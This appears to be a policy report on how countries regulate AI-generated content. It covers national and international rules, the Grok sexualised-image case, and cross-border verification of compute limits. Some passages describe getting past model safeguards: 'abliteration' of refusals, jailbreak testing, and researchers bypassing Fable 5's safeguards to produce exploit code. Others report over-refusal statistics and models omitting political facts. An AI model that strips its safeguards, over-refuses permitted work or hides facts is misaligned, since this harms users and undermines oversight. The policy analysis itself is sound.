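The EU drew the ban narrowly to protect free expression. It leaves out cartoons, physically impossible bodies, nudes of people who do not exist, and edits that don't make an existing intimate picture more revealing. Doctors may still use AI to produce medical images. Where national law allows, testers may try to make a system produce child abuse material to check its safeguards. Developers need this exception because they cannot show that a filter works without trying to get past it.

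The rules are least settled for open-weight models. Under the preamble, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how a company releases its system, including whether the release is open source. If someone has to retrain a downloaded model to make it produce the material, the publisher can argue that this was a "significant technical modification", but that argument is weak if changing one line of a settings file is enough.

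### Which chatbots British law covers

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act covers search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users can encounter other users' content. In February 2026, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) explained that a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot produce pornography.

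Suppose a man uses a chatbot to make a fake nude picture of a colleague. If he posts it on a social network, the network must treat it as illegal content. If he keeps it to himself, and the chatbot did not search the web and does not let users share pictures with one another, the Act's duties on illegal content do not apply to the chatbot. The company would only have to check its users' ages, because the picture is pornographic. The man can still be prosecuted, since creating or requesting such an image has been a crime since 6 February 2026.

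Ofcom enforces the age-check rule against chatbots. GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety* describes Ofcom's investigation of Novi, which runs an AI companion service. In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. But a rule about spreading these images doesn't cover creating them privately, which only the developer can prevent.

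### Australia and India

Australia's rules cover private conversations more easily. Its Online Safety Act lets the eSafety Commissioner register codes that industry groups write, and impose a standard where a code falls short. A standard in force since December 2024 requires generative AI services with a high risk of misuse to act against child sexual abuse and pro-terror material. Codes that took effect in March 2026 cover AI companions and other chatbots that can produce sexual content, graphic violence, or encouragement of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Their providers must keep such material from children, for example by checking users' ages or preventing the model from producing it. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million.

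Age rules avoid part of the dispute over free speech, because adults can still see the material. But the rules reduce privacy, since a service that wants to treat adults differently has to find out who they are.

Amendments to India's internet rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require a prominent label and a lasting digital record of origin on realistic synthetic images, video and audio. The labelling requirement does not cover plain text. Large social networks must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. Platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of a court or government order, down from 36, and intimate images within two hours of the victim's complaint.

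The Indian rules also cover refusal. Services that offer tools for making synthetic media must try to prevent child abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, forged documents, deceptive depictions of real people or events, and material about obtaining or preparing explosives and weapons. Content rules rarely mention weapons. But because the definition of synthetic media excludes text, this requirement would apply to a generated video about building a bomb and not to a chatbot's written instructions.

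Short deadlines help victims, because copies spread quickly. They also leave a company little time to question an order. A platform that has three hours to decide whether a piece of political satire is illegal will probably remove it, since the penalty for keeping it up could be much greater than any loss from deleting it.

### The United States

American federal law bans a narrower range of content. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty applies to services that mainly host what users post, so a chatbot that only creates images for the person using it probably isn't covered.

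In the United States, most rules specific to chatbots are state laws. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise be misled. Companies must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and referring people in crisis to help. For users they know are minors, they must give a reminder to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has a similar law covering reminders and signs of suicidal thoughts.

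The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what these laws can ban or require. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on virtual child pornography made without any real child, although Congress later banned such images if they are legally obscene. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. Most hate speech and most political falsehoods are legal in the United States, so courts would very likely strike down a law requiring chatbots to refuse to produce them.

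Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined to rule at that early stage that they do. If courts hold that a model's output is not speech, legislators would have more freedom to regulate it, but constitutional limits would probably remain because users also have a right to receive information.

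The US government has more freedom to set conditions on the language models it buys. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", and the White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025. The order does not apply to sales to other customers, but a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for government, so a contract term could affect the version the public uses. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its leading example of bias, and a later administration could define neutrality quite differently.

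### Grok's sexualised images

These laws overlap most on sexual images of real people, especially children. In late 2025 and early 2026, one chatbot produced such images in large numbers, which tested how well the laws work.

Users of the social network X could ask Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress a real person in a photograph. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. It also cites a report that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users.

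Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to Ofcom, X said on 15 January that it had restricted Grok, long before any regulator could reach a finding. Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster than Ofcom could by temporarily blocking Grok, and California's attorney general also opened an investigation. Publicity and blocking therefore produced results faster than proving a breach could.

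The scope of each law soon limited the formal cases. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* describes the two main cases. British law requires X to protect users from illegal content, while the EU's DSA requires it to assess and reduce wider risks, including the spread of such content. Both laws apply to X as a social network. Ofcom announced on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. The UK's data protection regulator could go further, because a photograph of a person is personal data. Its investigation covers X and xAI, and both the development and use of Grok.

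The EU's case against X depends partly on what X omitted from its risk reports. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission accepts her argument, other companies will find it harder to add a chatbot to a platform and leave it out of their risk reports.

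Progress since then has been slow. In February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts they controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still available. Restricting new requests does not delete existing images, so a regulator has to check both that the restrictions work and that the old images are gone.

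By 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed its case to illegal content, after X corrected a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records no finding on the main question. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January and had not reached a decision by early December.

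Politics may have added to the difficulty. Nolan (2026), in *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes*, reported in January that the British case risked a dispute with the United States over free speech. Vergnolle describes intense American pressure on Europe to enforce the DSA less. Neither source shows that politics caused the delay, and Ofcom had warned that such investigations typically take months. But if enforcement is this contentious for images that are illegal in both places, it will be even harder for misinformation or hate speech.

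Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce the ones it has. The case gives reasons for both. X already had a duty to assess its risks, and a prompt decision would have helped victims more than another statute. But the older platform laws did not clearly cover a company that makes such images in a private chat. The EU's new ban does, and Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links its adoption to the outrage over Grok. The ban will work only if authorities decide fairly quickly what "reasonable and adequate" safeguards are.

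### Where national rules agree

The table covers ordinary criminal and media law as well as rules written for AI, because a model's output can violate either. "Nearly all" refers to the broad prohibition, and countries differ on definitions and defences.

| Content | How many states prohibit it | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse images of real children | Nearly all | How quickly companies must act, and whether they must search for copies |
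| Wholly artificial sexual images of children | Most | US law protects some images that are not obscene |
| Intimate images of real adults without consent | Most of those compared here | Some laws punish only sharing; Britain also punishes creation, and the EU bans unsafe tools |
| Incitement to terrorism | Nearly all | The United States requires a close link to imminent violence; some states define terrorism very broadly |
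| Practical help with weapons of mass destruction | Nearly all, in some form | Mostly a matter for criminal and safety law; few content rules for AI name it |
| Pornography involving consenting adults | Some | China bans it and India bans publishing it; Britain and Australia restrict children's access |
| Hate speech | Many | The United States protects most of it; others disagree on which groups and words the law covers |
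| False information | Some | China bans it broadly; European and British law target particular kinds or risks; the United States protects much of it |
| Attacks on the political system or the nation's image | Some | China makes this a central test for chatbots; Western democracies generally protect peaceful criticism |
| Realistic synthetic media without a label | Some | China, the EU and India require labels; India leaves out text; American rules vary by state |

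## Would an international safety standard require content filtering?

Companies that sell access to powerful models would probably have to filter content to meet an international standard against severe harm, even if the standard never mentioned filters. No worldwide text so far requires developers to install a filter. Several call for results that a company would struggle to achieve without one, and the most recent of these focus more on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control than on speech.

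### What the texts ask for

The 21-country call of September 2026 does not mention filters, hate speech or disinformation. The version that Finland's president published relates to speech only through a general demand that AI comply with international law, which includes the law on free expression. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports his remarks on independent evaluation and openness about incidents and near misses, but none on content.

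Britain's planned Manchester Compact comes a little closer to addressing content filtering. The Prime Minister's Office says its fourth guardrail would keep AI "out of the hands of bad actors". A company could follow this rule about users by checking customers' identities, filtering their requests or keeping its weights private. A government could also claim to follow it by cutting off dissidents' access to AI.

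Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration in November. According to the text on Government.nl, they want common standards that focus on loss of control and on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, also acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They say it is important to address that risk while preserving the benefits of open weights, but do not promise any particular measure.

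Older texts deal with content more directly, mostly by recommending labels. The G7's 2023 *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* recommends that developers use watermarks or similar techniques, where feasible, so that people can recognise AI-generated content. The mark should identify the model or service but need not identify the user, which matters where people are safer publishing anonymously. The code also lists disinformation, alongside weapons and hacking, among the risks that developers should test for and reduce. A company could respond to that risk with a label or better sources instead of a refusal.

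The UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI without a vote in March 2024. It too encourages watermarking and labelling, and it affirms that human rights apply throughout the life of an AI system. The Global Digital Compact of September 2024 comes closest of the UN texts to requesting filters. It calls on companies to counter harms from AI-generated content, including hate speech and discrimination, and lists safeguards in a model's training as one way. Governments could accept this wording partly because the Compact is not binding and does not define hate speech, as a testable standard would have to.

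The Council of Europe's convention leans against filtering. It opposes the use of AI for unlawful censorship and requires parties to protect people's ability to form opinions freely. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) mentions measures against misinformation as one way to protect that ability, but adds that the provision does not change existing standards on free expression. A government therefore could not cite the convention as new authority to censor a chatbot.

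| Text | Weapons and hacking | False or hateful content | Labels | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21-country call | General safety testing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Paris Declaration | Main focus, with loss of control | Nothing | Nothing | Concern about removal of safeguards |
| Manchester Compact | Keep AI from "bad actors" | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hiroshima code | Risks to test for and reduce | Disinformation is a risk to test for and reduce | Yes, where feasible | No specific duty |
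| Council of Europe convention | Nothing specific | Protection of free opinion | Yes | No specific duty |
| UN resolution | Nothing specific | Tools to help users spot manipulation | Yes | No specific duty |
| Global Digital Compact | Nothing specific | Companies should counter hate speech and discrimination | Yes | Safeguards in training |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Mandatory risks to assess | Only if the risk is systemic | Separate EU code | Examples of suitable measures |

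### Required results and required filters

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these texts that names input and output filters, but it doesn't require them. It calls for signatories to adopt "appropriate" safety measures that withstand deliberate attack. It gives eight examples, including cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and opening access in stages, but signatories may choose other methods.

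In practice, a signatory has less freedom than this suggests. It may release a model only after judging the remaining risk acceptable, with a margin for the chance that people get past the safeguards. If that judgement depends on a safeguard, the signatory must test it against attacks such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) and further training. It must also describe the safeguard's limitations to the AI Office and list the topics it intends the model to refuse. A company would find it hard to justify releasing a hosted model with extensive knowledge of pathogens without a filter on either requests or answers.

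The Code therefore imposes a duty to reach a result. The alternative is a duty to install a particular device. For biological weapons, the first might require that skilled testers, given a set number of hours, fail to get a usable protocol for any agent on a list. The second might require a classifier to screen every answer. Four developers would fare very differently:

| Developer | Testers must fail to get a protocol | A classifier must screen every answer |
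|---|---|---|
| Sells access, with a strong classifier | Passes | Passes |
| Sells access, with a weak classifier | Fails | Passes |
| Sells access to a model that never learned the biology, with no classifier | Passes, unless testers can supply the missing knowledge | Fails |
| Publishes a capable model's weights with a removable classifier | Fails if testers remove the classifier and the model then helps | Passes on paper |

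Inspectors would find it much easier to check a duty to run a classifier than a duty to resist attacks, because they only have to confirm that the classifier is running. Checking resistance takes hundreds of attempted attacks, and attackers may find a better method the following week. China's standard imposes both kinds of duty by setting a refusal rate and a minimum size for the keyword library.

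Requiring a specific filtering method makes sense when the method needs little judgement and goes out of date slowly, as with matching uploads against known images of child abuse. It would be a poor choice for filtering weapons-related content. For example, a treaty that had required Anthropic's 2025 classifiers would have tied companies to a design that costs far more to run than its 2026 successor.

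The Code also covers some speech. One of the four risks that every signatory must assess is harmful manipulation, which includes the strategic distortion of beliefs among large populations. When signatories look for other risks, they must consider hateful, radicalising and false content. But these risks count as systemic only if they are specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and could have a significant effect across the EU market. A chatbot repeating a rumour that any small model could have written would not meet this test. Samwald and colleagues also list freedom of expression among the interests at risk, so a developer might have to treat an overbroad filter as a risk in itself.

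Few companies have to follow these rules; in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters said they had assumed only 5 to 15 would have systemic-risk duties. But those companies' products reach users in most countries, and CSET suggested in 2025 that the chapter may indicate which norms will shape expectations for frontier AI worldwide. If so, other countries are more likely to copy a duty to achieve a result than a list of filters.

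### The human rights test

A government that orders a filter restricts what people can ask and read. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds, and sets conditions for restricting it. Of the two countries that matter most here, the United States has ratified the Covenant, while China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it and so is not fully bound by it. The Covenant also does not directly bind a developer that refuses a question on its own initiative.

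The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, explained the conditions in its General Comment No. 34 of 2011. The first, legality, requires a law that defines the restriction precisely enough for people to know what it forbids and does not give officials unlimited discretion. The restriction must also serve an aim on Article 19's list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Finally, it must be necessary and proportionate, meaning that it works and that no milder measure would achieve the same protection.

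A duty to withhold instructions for a biological weapon has a legitimate aim. Since 2004 the UN Security Council has required every state to outlaw help for private groups that seek such weapons. The duty's legality depends on how it is drafted. A list of agents and activities would give fair notice, but a ban on "dangerous biology" would leave virologists unsure what it covered. A model can find and correct a novice's mistakes, which a library cannot, so the objection that a filter is unnecessary because the information is already in libraries is reasonable only for textbook facts.

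Proportionality is harder for today's filters to satisfy. In the RefusalBench tests, models refused a fifth of requests about ordinary human proteins, and a law that required this much caution would block a lot of harmless research. A narrow list of what must be filtered, access for verified researchers and a way to appeal would probably make the duty proportionate.

A ban on generating sexual images of children is easier to justify when the image shows a real child. An optional protocol to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child defines the material and requires its parties, including the United States and China, to criminalize its production. Such an image violates the child's rights, and a label would not repair the harm. A ban on wholly artificial images is harder to justify because no real child appears in them. A state then has to cite indirect harms, for example that the images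 distract investigators from real victims or help offenders groom children. Many states accept this reasoning, but American law does not always do so.

Text needs a narrower rule than pictures do. A filter that blocks text because of its subject alone could stop a survivor from writing about her childhood or a teacher from preparing a lesson on abuse. Scanning everyone's private conversations to find offenders would also restrict privacy, which the Covenant protects separately.

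A ban on output that harms a nation's image fails the Article 19 test because nobody can tell in advance which sentences it covers, and because sparing a government embarrassment is not one of the permitted reasons for restricting expression. To justify the ban on national security grounds, the government would have to show how a particular statement threatens the country. The Human Rights Committee considers even heads of state open to criticism.

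A narrower public-order rule could still apply to some political requests. The state can act to prevent violence if a user asks for a leaflet telling an angry crowd to burn down a ministry tonight, but it has no grounds to block a leaflet arguing that the president should resign. A law against inciting violence does not need to mention the president.

### How models handle political questions

Some models already withhold political information. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate. Government rules are an obvious explanation, but the training data may also contribute,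 because censors had removed much of the political material from the Chinese internet before developers collected text from it.

Models can censor without refusing to answer, by omitting or playing down important facts. Sander Noels and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, looked for both forms of censorship by asking 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six official UN languages. They found some censorship in every model, mostly tailored to the developer's home audience. Each model typically used one form rather than both. A cap on refusals, like China's, could therefore encourage a company to leave facts out instead.

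A company's caution can also serve a foreign government's interests. Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh found in *The Silence of the LLMs* that Google's Bard chatbot consistently refused questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, even when a Google search would have answered them. Whatever Google's reason, the refusals withheld information from Russian speakers that the Russian government would have liked to suppress.

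The models in these studies are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The studies still give some support to *AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World* (Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes, 2026), which argues that American and Chinese models embody their creators' political priorities. This policy brief cites Chinese and American government rules but does not test any models. It recommends giving countries a wider choice of suppliers, including open models. A worldwide rule on political answers would reduce that choice.

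### A narrow core or broader duties

Supporters of a narrow common core would limit an international content rule to practical help with weapons of mass destruction and major cyberattacks, and perhaps sexual images of children. The United States and China could both accept this in principle. American courts would probably strike down a much broader rule, and China would want a different one. Testers could also grade models' answers consistently, because chemists in Nairobi and Beijing can agree on whether a synthesis would work even if they disagree on whether a joke insults the nation. Hacking requests are harder to judge because defenders ask for much of the same help as attackers.

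But speech can contribute to mass violence too. In 2018 UN investigators concluded that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred in Myanmar, where the army had driven more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. A language model could write thousands of hateful messages, each for a different reader. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists widespread disinformation and large-scale manipulation as risks alongside engineered pandemics. Supporters of broader duties can also cite Article 20 of the Covenant, which requires states to prohibit advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. However, the United States ratified the Covenant with a reservation to that article.

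This is a good argument for treating some speech as a severe danger, but a weaker one for output filters. The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts drew up in a UN process in 2012, gives six factors for judging incitement: the context, the speaker's standing, the intent, the content and form, the reach, and the likelihood of harm. A filter that checks a single request has the content but little information about the other five factors. The same hateful paragraph could be propaganda for a militia or evidence that a journalist needs to translate.

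A company can learn more by watching for coordinated behaviour, such as hundreds of accounts asking for the same message written as if by invented people. Social networks can deal with the messages once they start to spread. States that want common duties on such campaigns could put those duties in a separate, optional protocol.

### The risk that filters spread to other uses

Defenders of free expression can object even to the narrow core, because once every major model has a filter that meets an international standard, governments may find other uses for it. There is a precedent in Britain, where the telecoms company BT introduced a system called Cleanfeed in 2004 to block child abuse images. In 2011, after film studios sued, the High Court ordered BT to use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The judge considered the cost to BT modest, partly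 because it already had the system.

Large developers already use classifiers, and China imposed political refusals without any treaty, but a standard could still bring filters to smaller companies and to countries that have none. Once a company has built the filters, it can easily add another subject. BT could argue against the order in open court, which is a real protection in Britain but much less of one in a country where a ministry can instruct a company in private.

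The design of the standard can reduce the danger. If the standard requires a result and leaves the method to developers, it does not need a shared blocklist or a central body that can alter every company's filter. The international body would only need tests, though governments could press it to make those cover more subjects. The treaty should therefore contain a closed list of subjects and require states to ratify any addition. Developers should publish the list of refusal topics that the EU Code has them send to the AI Office, so that outsiders can notice new ones. Testers should check that models still answer lawful political questions fully, since counting refusals would miss answers that leave out information.

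A government could still order political censorship under its own law, but it could not present the order as an international safety duty. To ensure this, the treaty should state plainly that it authorises no restriction on expression that Article 19 would forbid.

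## How would compliance be checked and enforced across borders?

Governments can already check some of a developer's claims about a model if the developer cooperates. They cannot yet reliably find out how a state uses its chips if that state is trying to cheat. Enforcing compliance depends less on new technology than checking it does. A country that hosts developers can cut off foreigners' access to their models within hours, as the United States did in June 2026.

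### What an inspector has to show

Suppose an agreement requires a developer to test whether each new model can help with weapons, run a filter on the service it sells, and keep every training run below a limit.

A test score alone does not show that a developer obeyed the testing rule, because the developer might have tested one model and sold another. An inspector can check for this by computing a digital fingerprint of the weights during the test and later comparing it with the fingerprint of the model in use. A match shows that the two files are the same without revealing their contents.

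An inspector can test a developer's content filter by sending forbidden requests through ordinary accounts. This exposes no trade secrets, but passing the test shows only that the filter stopped those requests on that day. The developer's own records of settings and blocked requests would be better evidence, though they are more sensitive.

The training limit is the hardest rule to check, because inspectors must account for computation that nobody reported. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into confirming that operators use chips as declared and ruling out undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating the chips as a goal in its own right.

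### Auditors inside the company

Most outside assessors work from public information and public products. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies grant any further access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. METR's review of Anthropic was unusually deep, but the public saw little of the best evidence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits in which outsiders could examine a model's internal workings, training records and use of computing power, and interview staff. It defines four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and assess the whole company.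 Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Allied governments that trust one another's companies could probably base an agreement on level 2. Rivals would want something closer to level 4, since each would suspect the other's developers of lying to the auditors, perhaps with their government's help.

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material secret. Under the auditing proposal, a few members of the team would read the most sensitive documents on site, and an AI system could summarise documents that even they should not see. The public would get a redacted report, and in some cases a regulator would get the full version. Nguyen and colleagues would separate results into public ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details of what a model can do. They also warn that a body with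 early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, so having auditors read the material on site is safer than collecting it in one office.

An audit can go out of date within days, because a developer may loosen its filter as soon as the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, and software to monitor the live service between audits.

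### Accounting for computation

Inspectors could check compliance with a training limit by comparing the training an operator declares with the computation its chips must have done.

Suppose a hypothetical data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips is subject to a limit of 10^25 FLOP. The operator declares one training run of exactly 10^25 FLOP over twelve weeks, but power meters show that the chips were busy throughout. At half their peak speed, they would have performed about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which leaves 2.6 × 10^25 unaccounted for. The operator says the chips spent the rest of the time answering customers' questions.

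To test that explanation, inspectors could repeat part of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides have secured. Suppose the operator's log has 1,000 equal segments and 50 of them are false. If inspectors rerun 60 segments at random, their chance of catching at least one false segment is about

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

and the reruns take only 6% of the original computation. The cluster could report whether each segment matched and keep the code and data to itself.

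Several problems stand in the way. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so an honest log may not match exactly. A cheat could design data or code to survive a partial rerun. Inspectors also need better ways to estimate from electricity use how much work the chips did. Baker and colleagues describe these as research problems and suggest a plausible approach to each, but much of the equipment does not exist yet. They set out six methods, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone:

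| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | A record of what each chip did | Some features are common; using them to verify a treaty is still research |
| Devices that tap the data passing between chips | Work that differs from the declared work | Research, though some versions could fit existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors, with partial reruns | Computation missing from the account | Research |
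| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation, including hidden sites | Ready to set up; effectiveness uncertain |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Has precedents; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Has precedents; other countries may find the evidence hard to check |

Features built into chips would reveal the most, but a government has to trust whoever designed and made the chip. China would have reason to doubt a record kept by an American chip, as the United States would with a Chinese one. External devices partly avoid this problem because both sides can inspect them before installation.

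A whistleblower programme needs no new equipment, but its value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If 500 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, someone almost certainly will. If only 20 know, the chance falls to about 18%. It may be lower still in a state laboratory whose staff fear prison, since that fear would affect all of them at once. A programme would therefore need a safe way to report abroad and protection for whistleblowers' families.

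These methods can also do harm. A tap that copies too much could leak a model, and a chip that inspectors can switch off remotely gives whoever controls the switch a great deal of power. Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring only very large uses of computing power and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Certifying countries

Verification tells governments that someone has broken a rule, but it does not make the violator stop. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would use trade for that purpose. Their scheme has five steps:

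1. An International AI Organization writes minimum standards together with national regulators and companies.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law. In one version it would license models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.
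3. The organisation examines the country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the country if both are adequate.
4. Certified countries refuse imports of products that contain AI from uncertified ones, and may refuse to sell them chips and models.
5. In the stronger version, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law to obtain certification.

The last step addresses a common weakness of treaties, which is that punishing a violator usually takes political effort that each government would rather leave to another. If the restrictions are already law, they apply unless governments act to lift them. But if one large market left, others could follow, and the scheme might then shrink to its weaker form or collapse.

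National regulators would inspect the companies in their own countries, so few technical secrets would reach the international body. It would still need some to set a sensible computation threshold. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without explaining the secret behind it, but they concede that this would persuade fewer people. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the international body to monitor its companies.

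The scheme covers only civilian AI. A government could move a dangerous project into its defence ministry, and certification would not reach it.

### A country that refuses

A rich, medium-sized country with one frontier developer and 20,000 H100 chips might refuse certification because its government does not want foreigners to judge its regulator. In this scenario, most large economies have already joined the certification system.

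Carmakers would feel the effects first. A carmaker that used the uncertified local model in its dashboards could no longer sell those cars abroad. It would switch to a certified model within months, and the local model's developer would lose that customer as well as its foreign subscribers. Both companies would then have a strong reason to lobby for certification.

The chip restrictions work more slowly. The country can't buy new chips, but it could still use the ones it has to train a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks, so the restrictions would mainly hold back later generations of models.

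If a developer publishes a model's weights, certified countries can forbid their companies to sell products built on the model, but they can't stop people from downloading it. Customs officers would also struggle to identify products the model had influenced. A car with the model inside is a clear case, but accounting software that the model helped to write would be harder to classify. Members would need a narrow definition of "containing AI" to keep the import rule from covering much of the world's software.

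A country that relies on export markets would probably give in and accept certification, since certification would take away little of its sovereignty and refusal would close those markets to it. It could hold out much longer if a large uncertified country sold it chips and bought its services. If the United States refused, members would have to deprive their own hospitals and companies of the best models to enforce the rule, so most would look for an exception.

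### Lessons from banks and airlines

Trager and colleagues modelled the scheme partly on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, and on ICAO, the civil aviation agency, which audits how well states oversee their airlines.

| | FATF | ICAO |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Laws, measured against 40 recommendations, and results, measured against 11 outcomes | A state's aviation law, licensing and ability to resolve safety problems |
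| How it applies pressure | "Grey" and "black" lists of countries with weak measures | Published audit results and warnings of significant safety concerns |
| Who imposes the cost | Governments and banks that treat listed countries as risky | Governments that bar a country's airlines |
| Reported result | 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012 | 23 accidents worldwide in 2019, compared with 41 in 1944, despite far more passengers |

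The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies more on reputation. Officials dislike seeing their country on a list beside states they regard as corrupt, and a listing can make foreign banks wary. But the rise in compliance mainly reflects countries adopting the rules, and nobody can measure money laundering well enough to say how far it fell. An AI body that counted new laws and regulators could report similar progress while developers took the same risks as before.

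Aviation has a more direct sanction: the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses other countries' oversight itself and can bar their airlines if that oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards. ICAO also helps countries improve. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained local staff. The fall in accidents is impressive, although better aircraft and navigation must explain much of it.

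Governments can check aircraft at airports, and they can control banks through the other banks they need to move dollars or euros. They can similarly control a paid AI service by blocking its website and payments, but downloaded model weights don't pass through any comparable checkpoint.

The major powers also agree more about aviation than about AI, because none of them gains from unsafe airliners, while each may hope to gain from a lead in AI. An international AI organisation could copy FATF's lists and ICAO's audits fairly quickly, but it could not count on states being as willing to act on them.

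### The June 2026 cut-off

The United States has already shown how fast access controls can take effect. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. On the afternoon of 12 June, it received a US order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

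The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and every model the company tested could produce the same code.

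The US government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

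This was very effective enforcement. Within 18 days the government had stopped a model worldwide and obtained a new safeguard and a set of promises. No international body could have done the same. But Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and if its tests are right, the flaw gave attackers only what they could get elsewhere. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set by statute and based on technical facts.

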